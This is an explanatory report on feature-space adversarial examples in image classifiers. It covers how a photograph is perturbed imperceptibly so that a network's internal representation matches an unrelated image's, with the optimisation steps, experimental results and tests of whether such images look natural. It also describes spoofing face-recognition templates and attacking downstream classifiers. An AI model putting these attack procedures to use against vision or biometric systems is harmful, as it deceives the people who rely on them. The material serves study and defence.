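# Feature-space adversarial examples: what they show about deep network representations and natural images

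## Images, representations and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, though it still seems ordinary to a person. Researchers have studied them most closely in image classifiers, which are deep neural networks that learn from labelled photographs to identify what is in new ones. These networks process a picture through many layers of computation to produce a label. The best-known attacks aim to change that label. In one example, an imperceptible pattern added to a photograph of a panda makes the network label it a gibbon.

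Feature-space adversarial examples target a network's intermediate layers. *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao et al., 2016) showed that a photograph can be changed imperceptibly so that the network's internal activity nearly matches its activity for a completely different photograph. This complicates attempts to understand a network by reading its internal activity, because they assume that the activity describes the picture. It also complicates the view that learned features follow the structure of natural images.

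### Pictures as points, layers as maps

A digital colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each usually a whole number from 0 to 255. A thumbnail of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has 150,528. If each number is a coordinate, the larger picture is a single point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. Every possible picture of that size is a point in this space, and nearly all of them look like television static.

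Distance in pixel space is a poor guide to whether two images have similar content. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) point out in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that images of the same object from two viewpoints can be relatively far apart in pixel space. One hope for deep networks is that their layers represent such images as close together.

Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, its activations. All the activations that a layer computes for an image x make up the representation of x at that layer, usually written φ(x). Here φ is the whole calculation from pixels to that layer. It maps the space of images to a space of representations, which can have more or fewer dimensions. AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, takes in 150,528 numbers, expands them to more than 250,000 activations in its first layer, and narrows them to 4,096 shortly before it produces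 its 1,000 class scores. Some networks, known as encoders, end with an embedding instead of class scores. An embedding is a representation that other programs can search or compare.

Two measures of distance between representations recur in the literature. Euclidean distance is the everyday kind: subtract the two lists, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. Cosine similarity compares directions only:

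cos(φ(x), φ(y)) = φ(x)·φ(y) / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖φ(y)‖)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If one image produces double the activations of another, the cosine similarity of their representations is 1, although the Euclidean distance between them may be large. Neither number means much without a baseline. For CLIP, an encoder that places pictures and captions in one shared space, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that photographs have a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with a vague caption that fits them, such as "an image of a cat", and that white noise scores about 0.25 with the same captions.

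### The Jacobian

What does a small change to the picture do to the representation? The Jacobian answers this. It is a table with one row for each activation and one column for each pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which that activation changes as that pixel value changes. If η is a small perturbation, a list of changes to the pixel values, then

φ(x + η) ≈ φ(x) + J(x)η

where J(x) is the Jacobian at x. This is the best local linear approximation to φ: as η shrinks, the error shrinks faster than η does. The table differs from one image to the next, so it describes the network's behaviour only in the neighbourhood of one picture.

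For AlexNet's 4,096-number layers, the Jacobian has 4,096 rows and 150,528 columns, so there are at least 146,432 independent directions in which a very small change to the picture leaves the representation unchanged, to a first approximation. In other directions, the representation can move a long way, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why for the simplest case.

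Suppose an activation is a weighted sum of the pixel values, and an attacker may change each value by at most ε. To increase the activation as much as possible, the attacker adds ε where the weight is positive and subtracts it where the weight is negative. The activation then increases by εmn, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of pixel values, so the effect grows with n even though ε stays fixed. For example, if each weight has size 0.01 and each of 150,528 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by 1/255, the activation moves by about 5.9. If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the changes would cancel and the activation would typically move by about 0.015. This is why networks can tolerate a good deal of random noise and still fail under a much fainter computed pattern.

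### Attacks on the label

The first adversarial examples for deep networks were label adversaries, images perturbed slightly with the sole aim of changing the predicted class. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a classifier output a chosen wrong label while keeping all pixel values in their legal range. The exact problem is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the network's error on the chosen label, adjusting the weighting until the classifier output that label. This worked for every image and network they tried. On handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, a typical change of about 0.06 per pixel reduced small networks' accuracy to zero. Random noise more than fifteen times as strong made the digits barely readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

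The perturbations also partly transferred from one network to another, so the networks share only part of the weakness. Examples built against one small network raised the error of a second network of a different size to 20.3%, whereas stronger random noise caused no errors. Another model, built on different features, made errors only 2.7% of the time.

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as improbable "pockets" that random sampling around an image would rarely hit. Goodfellow and colleagues thought they were much less unusual. If a network behaves almost linearly near an image, a single step in the right direction should be enough to fool it, without a careful search. Their fast gradient sign method takes this step by computing how the network's error changes with each pixel value and moving every value by ε in the direction that increases the error. On handwritten digits,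 with a fairly large ε of 0.25, one step fooled a good classifier on 89.4% of the images, and its average confidence in its answers was 97.6%.

Adversarial attacks are now standardly limited by a perturbation bound, δ, which is the largest change an attacker may make to any one pixel value. Image files usually store a colour value in 8 bits, so the smallest change they can record is one step in 255, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that a sensible classifier should ignore anything finer than that. This report always gives δ out of 255. Sabour and colleagues mostly used 10, and Salvatore and colleagues use 8, the common choice for small images. The bound only roughly reflects what people can see, and Sabour and colleagues admit that better measures exist, but it does prevent an attacker from concentrating the change in a few pixels, where it would be visible.

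Most later attacks repeat the single step many times. With a bound in force, the allowed images form a box around the original, and the search goes like this:

1. Compute the gradient, meaning the rate at which the chosen objective changes with each pixel value.
2. Move every value a small distance in the direction that improves the objective.
3. Project back into the box: set any value that has strayed outside to the nearest permitted one.
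4. Repeat until the objective stops improving.

This procedure is projected gradient descent (or ascent, if the objective should go up). In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar values of the network's error. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though a rare, worse perturbation could still exist somewhere in the box. The objective doesn't have to involve labels. If it is the distance between two representations instead, the same kind of search produces a feature adversary.

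The obvious defence is to train on the attacks. In robust training, also called adversarial training, the network learns from perturbed images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with their one-step method, and the error rate on perturbed digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the network did fail it was still sure of itself, with an average confidence of 81.4%. Mądry and colleagues gave the idea its usual form, a minimum over a maximum:

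minimise over the network's weights: the average, over images, of the largest error that any allowed perturbation can cause

Adversarial training uses projected gradient search to find a perturbation of each training image that increases the network's error, then adjusts the weights with an ordinary training step to reduce that error. In 2017, networks trained this way correctly classified over 89% of handwritten digits under attack, and 46% of images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

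Robust networks have improved since those figures were reported, but networks with standard training are still vulnerable. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues reported one that labels 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but none when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8.

### What photographs have in common

Whether a perturbed photograph still counts as a natural image depends on what natural images are like, which an older literature in vision science describes. Its most basic finding is that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and that this correlation weakens with distance. *Natural Image Statistics and Neural Representation* (Simoncelli and Olshausen, 2001) reviews the evidence, including an experiment in which people guessed the values of missing pixels. Their guesses were accurate enough to imply that each pixel held only about 1.4 bits of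 information out of a possible 4.

The same regularity can be described in terms of spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, some broad and some fine. A wave's spatial frequency, f, is the number of cycles it completes over a given distance, and the power at f measures how much of the image's contrast the waves at that frequency carry. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², so doubling the frequency leaves about a quarter of the power. Static has equal power at all frequencies. Even a faint pattern with this flat spectrum, when added to a photograph, will be most detectable, by a measuring instrument if not by eye, in the finest detail, where the photograph has little power.

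The law is surprisingly robust. In the 1990s Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park and measured an exponent of 1.81. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, recount that turning every pixel in those pictures pure black or pure white changed the exponent by only 0.01. They also give Ruderman's explanation, which compares an image to overlapping cardboard shapes of many sizes, each in its own shade of grey. Brightness is constant within a shape and jumps at its edge, and with a suitable spread of sizes the image looks statistically the same at any magnification.

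An image can have the spectrum of a natural photograph without looking like one. Simoncelli and Olshausen show noise whose power falls off as it does in natural images, and it looks like cloud, with no edges or contours. Conversely, parts of a scene that look very different can have similar spectra. *Multiscale relevance of natural images* reports low-frequency exponents of 2.0 ± 0.1 for fifteen patches of a savanna photograph, ranging from plain sky to tangled branches. Batterman and Woodward add that statistics on pairs of pixels can help to decide whether two pixels belong to the same object, but are not enough to distinguish a dog from a cat. That requires relations among many pixels at once.

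According to the manifold hypothesis, photographs lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. A manifold is a smooth surface, possibly curved, that may have fewer dimensions than the space around it, as the Earth's two-dimensional surface does in three-dimensional space. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) calls the hypothesis controversial and repeats two standard arguments for it: small changes in brightness or contrast turn one natural image into another, and pixels drawn at random almost never make a meaningful picture.

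The second argument shows only that photographs are rare, not that they form a surface. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that different classes of image have different dimensions, so several separate surfaces fit better than one. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to estimate how probable an image is, and found that the local dimension also varies greatly with content. Around some images, a small change in any direction gives another plausible image, while around others, most directions give implausible ones, even for changes finer than an image file can record. "The natural-image manifold" is therefore best read as shorthand for the small, structured part of image space that photographs occupy, with little implied about its shape.

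### Two ways to be off the manifold

A popular account of adversarial examples says that they push an input off this manifold, into territory where the network has learned nothing. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a survey of the field, compare them on these grounds to optical illusions. But "off the manifold" can mean two things. An image is off-manifold in pixel space if its pixel statistics are unlike any photograph's. It is off-manifold in feature space if its representation at some layer is unlike the representations that photographs produce. All four combinations are conceivable:

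| | Representation like a photograph's | Representation unlike a photograph's |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels like a photograph's | An untouched photograph of a car | An untouched photograph of something so odd that its activations fall far from those of the usual photographs |
| Pixels unlike a photograph's | The car photograph plus a faint pattern that gives it a dog's representation | Static that produces a combination of activations no photograph produces |

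What belongs in the top right cell depends on the photographs used for comparison, and with a complete collection the cell would be empty by definition. The perturbed car in the bottom left also calls for caution, because it is very close to a real photograph and, if Guth and colleagues are right, how far a faint pattern moves a picture from the manifold depends on the picture.

Salvatore and colleagues start from random noise and adjust it until a standard network classifies it as a cat with high confidence. The resulting images still look like noise. The label alone does not show whether the network's activations for these images resemble those for a photograph of a cat.

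The two columns call for different diagnoses. An adversarial image with a strange representation fits the popular account, in which the network has been given an input it can't handle and someone monitoring its activations could tell. An image in the bottom left cell gives no such warning. Goodfellow and colleagues identified part of this problem in 2014. They noted that computer vision often treats the distance between a network's features as a measure of how different two pictures look, and that adversarial examples break this correspondence. If a picture of a car has a representation that matches a dog's, it is unclear what the network's representation has been tracking.

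## Making one photograph share another's representation

Sara Sabour, Yanshuai Cao, Fartash Faghri and David Fleet of the University of Toronto posted a first draft of their paper in November 2015 and published it in 2016 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. They chose a layer and two photographs, a source image and a guide image, then searched for a barely altered version of the source that would produce the guide's activations at that layer. They targeted these activations rather than the label. The altered image is called a feature adversary.

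The idea had been tried before deep networks took over computer vision, when many programs described images with HOG, a hand-designed method that records how strongly edges run in each direction within each small patch. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) altered one picture so that it took on another's HOG description while keeping its own appearance. This worked when the patches barely overlapped, and less well as the overlap grew. The patches that feed a deep network's activations overlap heavily, so it was not at all obvious that the method would work there.

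### The objective

The search solves this problem:

minimise ‖φ(x) − φ(g)‖² over images x, with |xᵢ − sᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel value i

Here s is the source, g is the guide and φ gives the representation at the chosen layer. The formula uses no class labels. Sabour and colleagues found that a single bound, δ = 10 (about 4% of the range from black to full brightness), worked for most images and networks with negligible visible distortion. They raised it only for layers close to the input.

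The gradient of the objective at an image x is 2J(x)ᵀ(φ(x) − φ(g)), where J(x) is the Jacobian. The difference φ(x) − φ(g) gives the gap between each activation and the guide's. Multiplying by the transposed Jacobian turns these gaps into one entry per pixel value, which is large if changing that value would close many gaps at once. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, finds this product in one backward pass without constructing the full Jacobian.

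Sabour and colleagues used L-BFGS-B, a general-purpose optimiser, to follow the gradient. Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS-B also uses the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, so it can take longer and better-aimed steps. The final B stands for "bounds", the lowest and highest values the user sets for each variable. Here, the bounds were the source's pixel value minus 10 and plus 10.

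L-BFGS-B is slow, and later work mostly dropped it. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, took plain gradient steps, each scaled so that the largest change to any pixel value was one unit. The objective is still used. Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, used it with projected gradient descent against a small vision transformer that gives a planning program its view of a scene. With δ = 8 they closed 82–97% of the squared distance to the target, but their targets were altered versions of the same scene rather than unrelated photographs.

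### A car with a dog's representation

Sabour and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a fancy car and one of a dog called Max. Their main network was Caffenet, a close copy of AlexNet released in 2014 and trained to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. Its layer FC7 has 4,096 activations and comes just before the class scores. To match the two photographs there, the search runs as follows:

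1. Feed the photograph of Max through Caffenet and store the 4,096 activations at FC7. This target never changes.
2. Feed the car through and measure the distance between its activations and Max's. Call it 100 units.
3. Compute how the squared distance would change with each of the car's 154,587 pixel values.
4. Let L-BFGS-B adjust the pixel values, keeping each within 10 of where it started.
5. Feed the altered car through, measure the distance again and return to step 3. In one of the main experiments, the search stopped after at most 500 rounds.

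For a typical pair, the distance falls from 100 units to about 12. The altered picture still looks like the same car, but its activations at FC7 are almost identical to Max's. Sabour and colleagues found no natural image in which a viewer could make out the guide, whereas simply blending the two photographs would leave a faint dog visible. The difference between the altered picture and the original also had little visible structure.

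### How close the match gets

The main experiment at FC7 covered more than 20,000 pairs. The guides came from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but there were only 20 source images: five each from ImageNet's training, validation and test sets, and five chosen by hand for variety. For other layers, which required more computation, Sabour and colleagues used 2,000 pairs with guides from 100 classes. There is therefore broader evidence that a photograph can imitate almost any guide than that almost any photograph can serve as the source. A separate set of 100 random pairs adds support for the second claim.

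They measured success by the distance that remained between the altered image and the guide, divided by the original distance between source and guide. A ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. Below 0.5, the altered image must be closer to the guide than to its own source. These are the average ratios for Caffenet:

| Layer | Activations | δ = 5 | δ = 10 | δ = 15 | δ = 20 | δ = 25 |
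|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 (early) | 186,624 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Norm2 (early) | 43,264 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| FC7 (late) | 4,096 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The method almost never failed outright at FC7. Even with δ = 5, only 0.1% of pairs stayed at a ratio of 0.8 or more.

The early layers are much harder to match, partly because they have more activations. A perfect match at Conv2 would mean meeting 186,624 conditions by adjusting 154,587 pixel values, while FC7 has only 4,096 conditions. But size doesn't explain the whole difference. Norm2 has less than a quarter as many activations as Conv2, yet its ratios are practically the same, and Conv3, the next layer up, is larger than Norm2 but easier to match. Depth seems to matter separately, perhaps because each activation at Conv2 depends on a patch only 51 pixels wide, while one at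 FC7 depends on the whole picture, so many more tiny changes can add up. Training can't be the whole reason, because ratios are also far lower at FC7 than at the early layers in an untrained Caffenet.

To judge whether a ratio of 0.12 is small, Sabour and colleagues compared the altered images' distances with those between ordinary photographs. The altered image was usually much closer to its guide than photographs in the guide's class are to their own nearest neighbours. In the example, the car's representation would be closer to Max's than a dog photograph's typically is to that of the most similar photograph of the same breed. The altered images had also moved far from their sources. Only 8% were still closer to their source than two photographs of the source's class are on average.

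Distances can mislead where representations are crowded in one region and sparse in another, so the team also compared neighbours. For 100 random pairs on each of six networks, with δ = 10, they found the three images whose representations were closest to the altered image and the three closest to the guide. They left the guide itself out of the first list, since the search had put it there. In most cases the two lists were identical:

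| Network | Year | Training photographs | All three neighbours shared | At least two shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | ImageNet | 72% | 97% |
| Caffenet | 2014 | ImageNet | 71% | 95% |
| VGG CNN-S | 2014 | ImageNet | 84% | 100% |
| AlexNet, scenes | 2014 | Places205 | 91% | 100% |
| AlexNet, hybrid | 2014 | Places205 and ImageNet | 85% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet | 2015 | ImageNet | 87% | 100% |

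An image search engine that compared these representations would therefore return much the same pictures for the altered car as for the dog.

The team also checked whether the altered image sat in as crowded a spot as the guide. They took its average distance to its three nearest neighbours and ranked it against the other images in the class. On Caffenet, the median difference in rank between the altered image and the guide was about 6 percentage points, but the difference varied widely and reached 65 points in the worst case.

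All six networks are convolutional classifiers from 2012 to 2015, and none had robust training. The figures describe that generation.

### Why a match does more than a wrong label

Each layer's only input is the previous layer's output, so the whole network can be written as h(φ(x)), where φ is everything up to the chosen layer and h is everything after it. If φ(x) = φ(g) for the altered car x and the dog g, then h(φ(x)) = h(φ(g)), whatever h does. The network must then give both images the same label, the same 1,000 class scores and the same confidence.

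Changing an image's label is much easier than making it share another image's representation. Sabour and colleagues point out that a huge region of FC7's space leads to any given class. A label adversary may end up anywhere in that region, while a feature adversary has to end up near one particular point.

The attack can be made before the function h exists. Many developers download a ready-made encoder and train their own small classifier on its embeddings. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) exploit this in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* by training a second network, called a generator, to perturb each image so that its embedding matches that of a chosen target image. Any classifier later trained on the encoder's embeddings should then give the perturbed image and the target image the same class.

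Real matches are only approximate, but there is a limit to how far the later outputs can differ. For each layer there is a constant L such that the layer's outputs for two inputs differ by at most L times the difference between the inputs. Szegedy and colleagues calculated upper limits on these constants for AlexNet, and the limit for the last layer is 4. If two images are a distance d apart at FC7, their lists of class scores are therefore at most 4d apart. The gap between any two scores can then differ between the images by at most 4√2·d, or about 5.7d. So if the guide's top class leads the runner-up by more than 5.7d, the altered image must get the same label.

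A difference that passes through several layers can grow by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants, a rule that the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives for feedforward networks in general. From Pool5, the last layer before AlexNet's three fully connected ones, the multiplier is 3.12 × 4 × 4, or about 50. From the pixels it is about 790,000, even without the normalisation layers, which is so loose a limit that it rules out almost nothing. These are worst cases, and actual differences may be far smaller. Still, a near match late in the network guarantees much more about the output than an equally near match early on.

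For 100 random pairs matched at Caffenet's FC7 with δ = 10, the network assigned the altered image the guide's class in 95% of cases and a class that was neither the guide's nor the source's in the other 5%. It made no difference whether the network had been trained on the source image. The other networks assigned the guide's class in 97% to 100% of cases.

Lei and colleagues trained their generator on CIFAR-10 images and tested it on classifiers for a different set of animal photographs. The classifiers gave 61% of the altered images the target's class on average, ranging from 21% to 98% across ten encoders. When the generator was trained on the animal photographs themselves, the average rose to 98%. Presumably the altered images matched the target's representation less closely when the generator had not been trained on that kind of picture.

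A face recognition program may have no later layers and instead compare a photograph's representation with a stored template, accepting the person if the distance is small enough. Rozsa and colleagues tested this with VGG Face, a network trained on 2,622 people. They altered one photograph of each of twelve people to imitate every other person in the set, allowing up to 500 steps per attempt. About 98% of attempts succeeded against the complete classifier. Against programs that compared representations directly, every attempt with the six people from outside the training set succeeded, generally with less visible changes. The distance thresholds were fairly strict, letting through only one in a thousand ordinary mismatched faces.

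This reasoning does not apply to a different network, whose layers compute a different φ. Sabour and colleagues tested images built for one network on the others, which misclassified 54% of them on average, though usually not as the guide's class. Networks of that period also mislabelled many unaltered photographs, so the perturbations explain only part of the 54%.

Later attacks carried more of the guide over to other networks. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), feature matching first succeeded in transferring a chosen class between networks in 2019. *Perturbing Across the Feature Hierarchy* (2020) reported that attacking several layers at once was about ten times as effective at this as attacking the output layer. Different networks evidently share more features than the 2016 test showed.

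### Turning representations back into pictures

Distances and labels are summaries. To get a more direct view of what the altered images' representations contained, Sabour and colleagues turned them back into pictures. They borrowed the method from Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, who start from random noise and adjust it until its representation matches a given one, φ₀. They minimise

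‖φ(x) − φ₀‖² / ‖φ₀‖² + λR(x)

where R(x) is a penalty that grows with extreme pixel values and with abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and λ sets its weight. The first term is the feature-adversary objective again, apart from the scaling. The difference lies in what keeps the search in check. A feature adversary has to stay within δ of a particular photograph, whereas an inversion can go anywhere but pays a price for looking unlike photographs in general.

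Applied to ordinary photographs, the method shows how much detail survives at each depth of an AlexNet copy. Mahendran and Vedaldi recovered the original almost exactly from the first few layers. Their reconstructions from the other convolutional layers were recognisable but grew more blurred with depth. Reconstructions from the 4,096-number layers had similar parts in a different arrangement. For example, the reconstruction of a flamingo photograph contained several flamingos of different sizes in different places.

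Sabour and colleagues applied this to a source, its guide and three versions of the source altered to match the guide at Conv3, Pool5 and FC7 respectively. They reconstructed each image from each of the three layers. Reconstructions of the altered images looked more like the source at lower layers and more like the guide at higher ones. In almost all cases, the guide began to appear at the layer where the search had matched it. An image matched at FC7 can thus still yield the source (the car) at Conv3 and the guide (the dog) only near the top of the network. For the version matched at Conv3, the Conv3 reconstruction mixed the two, as expected from a partial match.

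The penalty strongly influences how the reconstructions look. The altered car has nearly the same FC7 representation as the dog, so it would satisfy the first term of the objective well. The method returns something like a dog because it favours smooth images and has no information about the car. When Mahendran and Vedaldi greatly weakened the penalty, they still got very accurate matches, but the images barely resembled natural ones. An inversion shows a fairly photograph-like image with a given representation, which may look quite different from the image that produced that representation.

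Tatu and colleagues had shown that visibly different images could share a representation, which is in tension with the claim that a representation reveals its image. Mahendran and Vedaldi acknowledged this in 2014, but replied that such tricks need a kind of structured, fine-grained noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. That is a fair defence of inversion for unaltered photographs, but it doesn't help someone who has to interpret a representation without knowing whether the input was altered. With only FC7, that person would reconstruct a dog and have no reason to suspect that the input showed a car, although the earlier layers could still reveal it.

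### Where the method failed

Sabour and colleagues also report that the method was unreliable on handwritten digits and low-resolution images, though they don't say how often it worked poorly. With LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, it worked for some digits and some CIFAR-10 photographs. For others, they had to loosen the bound so far that traces of the guide became visible.

Small pictures give an attacker fewer pixel values to change. A handwritten digit has 784, compared with 154,587 for a Caffenet input. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments, changing just a digit's label typically required altering pixel values by about 15 out of 255, so it is not very surprising that copying a whole representation often failed with δ = 10.

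Low resolution doesn't reliably protect a network, however. Lei and colleagues attacked ten encoders trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. When the generator and the classifier both used CIFAR-10, the classifier assigned the target's class to at least 99.98% of the altered images on every encoder. That score counts matching labels rather than measuring the distance between representations, so it doesn't prove that the representations matched as closely as Caffenet's did. But it suggests that the trouble in 2016 came as much from the particular networks as from the size of the images.

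The other failure involved a full-sized network, a Caffenet trained on ImageNet that Sabour and colleagues then fine-tuned on Flickr Style, a set of photographs labelled by visual style. They could easily match a guide at FC8, the layer that holds the class scores, but at FC7, one layer earlier, the search often stopped before it got close.

FC8's scores are weighted sums of FC7's 4,096 activations, so the attack could control the combinations that decided the style without reproducing the activations themselves. In this network, it could reproduce the guide's predicted style but often not its representation. Sabour and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had distorted FC7 to suit the new task, so that it no longer described images in general and minimising Euclidean distance there was no longer useful, but they didn't test this. They also list network depth, the size of the patch that each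 activation depends on and the type of image as possible reasons for the failures, and leave all three to later work.

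## Do the copied representations look natural?

The 2016 paper also claimed that feature adversaries are inliers, meaning that a statistical test can't distinguish their representations from those of real photographs nearby. Being close to the guide doesn't prove this, because the activations that photographs produce vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. Even a small step in the wrong direction could produce a combination of activations that no photograph has, which would put the altered car off-manifold in feature space.

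### Two tests around the guide

Sabour and colleagues found the 20 photographs whose representations had the highest cosine similarity to the guide's and picked 15 of them at random as reference points. They kept the other five for comparison, along with the 41st to 50th nearest photographs. An altered image counts as an inlier if it scores about the same as these comparison photographs. The experiment used the same 20 source images as before, with three guides from each of 30 classes, at the Pool5 and FC7 layers of Caffenet.

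One test is a local Gaussian model. A curved surface looks flat from close up, so if representations lie on a manifold, those around the guide should lie near a plane, possibly one with several dimensions. A method known as probabilistic PCA fits such a plane to the reference points. It produces a cloud of probability that stretches along the few directions in which the points vary most and has the same small thickness in every other direction. Because a plane through points on a curved surface generally misses the guide by a little, Sabour and colleagues shifted the cloud to put the guide at its centre. A representation's score is its log-likelihood, L, minus the guide's:

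L(z) − L(g) = −½ (z − g)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − g), with C = WWᵀ + σ²I

Here z is the representation being tested and g is the guide's. W contains the main directions, scaled to the spread along them, and σ is the spread in all other directions. The guide scores 0 and everything else scores lower. The score falls only a little when a point moves along the plane, but much more when it moves off it.

This model fits poorly if the neighbours are sparse or the surface curves sharply, so the other test does without a plane. From the middle of a village, the houses lie in all directions, but from a distant hill they all lie in roughly the same direction. Likewise, the reference points should lie in a narrower range of directions from an outlier than from a point among them. Angular consistency compares the directions from z to the k reference points x₁, …, xₖ with the directions from the guide to the same points:

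Ω(z, g) = (1/k) Σᵢ (xᵢ − z)·(xᵢ − g) / (‖xᵢ − z‖ ‖xᵢ − g‖)

Each term is the cosine of the angle at xᵢ between the line to z and the line to g. If z coincides with the guide, every term equals 1, the highest possible value.

Sabour and colleagues concluded from the distributions of scores that the altered images were inliers at both layers, and the two tests gave very similar results. In the Gaussian test, the results changed little whether the guide photographs came from the network's training set or were new to it. They took this as a sign that the phenomenon is a property of the representation itself, not a failure to generalise to new images.

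### Label adversaries fit less well

For comparison, the team made label adversaries with the method of Szegedy and colleagues. These images had no guide, so the team centred the Gaussian model on the photograph with the nearest representation, and the label adversaries fitted the model poorly. Their representations also tended not to be close to that photograph's, whereas those of feature adversaries were close to their nearest photograph's.

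Another comparison counted active units, meaning activations above zero. Caffenet replaces negative values with zero, so each image leaves many units inactive. Sabour and colleagues took the units that were active for both the source and its altered version, as a share of those active for either:

| Layer | Feature adversary | Label adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 78% | 94% |
| Conv3 | 60% | 85% |
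| Conv5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

The proportion of active units hardly changed at the convolutional layers for either kind of adversary. At FC7, the proportion differed from the source's by an average of 7 percentage points for feature adversaries and 13 for label adversaries. A feature adversary thus switches off many of the source's units and switches on a similar number of others, and this happens to some extent even at the first layer.

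This comparison doesn't depend on the choice of a centre, but it is weak evidence of naturalness. A successful copy of an unrelated photograph must lose most of the source's active units, whereas a label adversary need only cross a nearby class boundary. The method for making label adversaries also favours small perturbations, so they are less likely to move far from the source.

### Closeness or naturalness?

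Both tests are built around the guide, and the search had already brought the altered image's representation closer to the guide's. A high score may therefore reflect closeness to the guide more than naturalness. The argument below is an inference from the two formulas, not a published finding.

Angular consistency can be high even for a representation that no image could produce. If z lies at a distance a from the guide, in a direction at right angles to that of a reference point at distance d, the term for that reference point is d/√(d² + a²). This is 0.71 when z is as far from the guide as the reference point is, 0.89 at half that distance, and 0.97 at a quarter. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to any given one. If one added random numbers to the guide's activations until the result was half as far from the guide as the reference points are, the score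 would therefore be about 0.89. But the random numbers would also push about half of the guide's inactive units below zero, which no image can do in this network.

The Gaussian model has a similar weakness. Fifteen points vary around their average in at most 14 directions, out of 4,096 at FC7 and 9,216 at Pool5. In the remaining directions, at least 4,082 at FC7, the model uses a single thickness σ. The penalty there depends only on how far z is from the plane of those 14 directions, so the model penalizes a direction in which photographs often vary as much as one in which they never vary. Halving the distance also cuts the penalty to a quarter. If photographs near the guide vary in more than 14 directions, the comparison photographs will also lie partly off the plane and score badly, which makes the test easier to pass.

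The altered images at FC7 had this advantage, since most of them lay very close to their guides. Closeness to the guide may also explain why images fitted the Gaussian model less well when Sabour and colleagues took a single gradient step towards the guide's representation instead of running the full search. One step presumably leaves an image further from the guide.

A stronger test would compare altered images with photographs at the same distance from the guide, perhaps by stopping the search early. It would estimate the natural spread from thousands of photographs instead of 15. It would also include a control that should fail, such as the guide's activations plus random numbers of the same overall size as the altered image's error. If the control passed, the test would be measuring closeness to the guide. Finally, the test could leave out the comparison with the guide and check whether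 a large set of altered images, made with many guides, has the same distribution of representations as a set of new photographs.

Closeness still matters, because a near match at FC7 is natural enough for the network's output. But someone who examined the layer itself might be able to tell the copy from a natural representation.

### The case for outliers

Other researchers have come to the opposite conclusion about adversarial images, mostly by studying label adversaries. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle quadruples the number of points inside it. In a solid, doubling the radius of a ball multiplies the number by eight, and in m dimensions by 2ᵐ. If F(r) is the share of the data within a distance r of a point,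 the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at that point is the value that r·F′(r)/F(r) approaches as r shrinks to zero. The distances r₁, …, rₖ to the k nearest neighbours, in increasing order, give an estimate:

LID ≈ −1 / [(1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ/rₖ)]

In a high-dimensional region, most neighbours are nearly as far away as the furthest one, so the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is large. An average logarithm of −0.5 gives an estimate of 2, and an average of −0.05 gives 20. Points with the same local density can have different LIDs. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a clean point and an adversarial point have the same number of neighbours at the same average distance, but the clean point's LID is about 1.5 and the adversarial point's is about 4.4.

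They expected adversarial images to score higher because an attack can change every pixel and so isn't confined to the few directions in which natural data vary. An image pushed slightly off one class's manifold should also have neighbours from several classes, which together span more dimensions than any one class.

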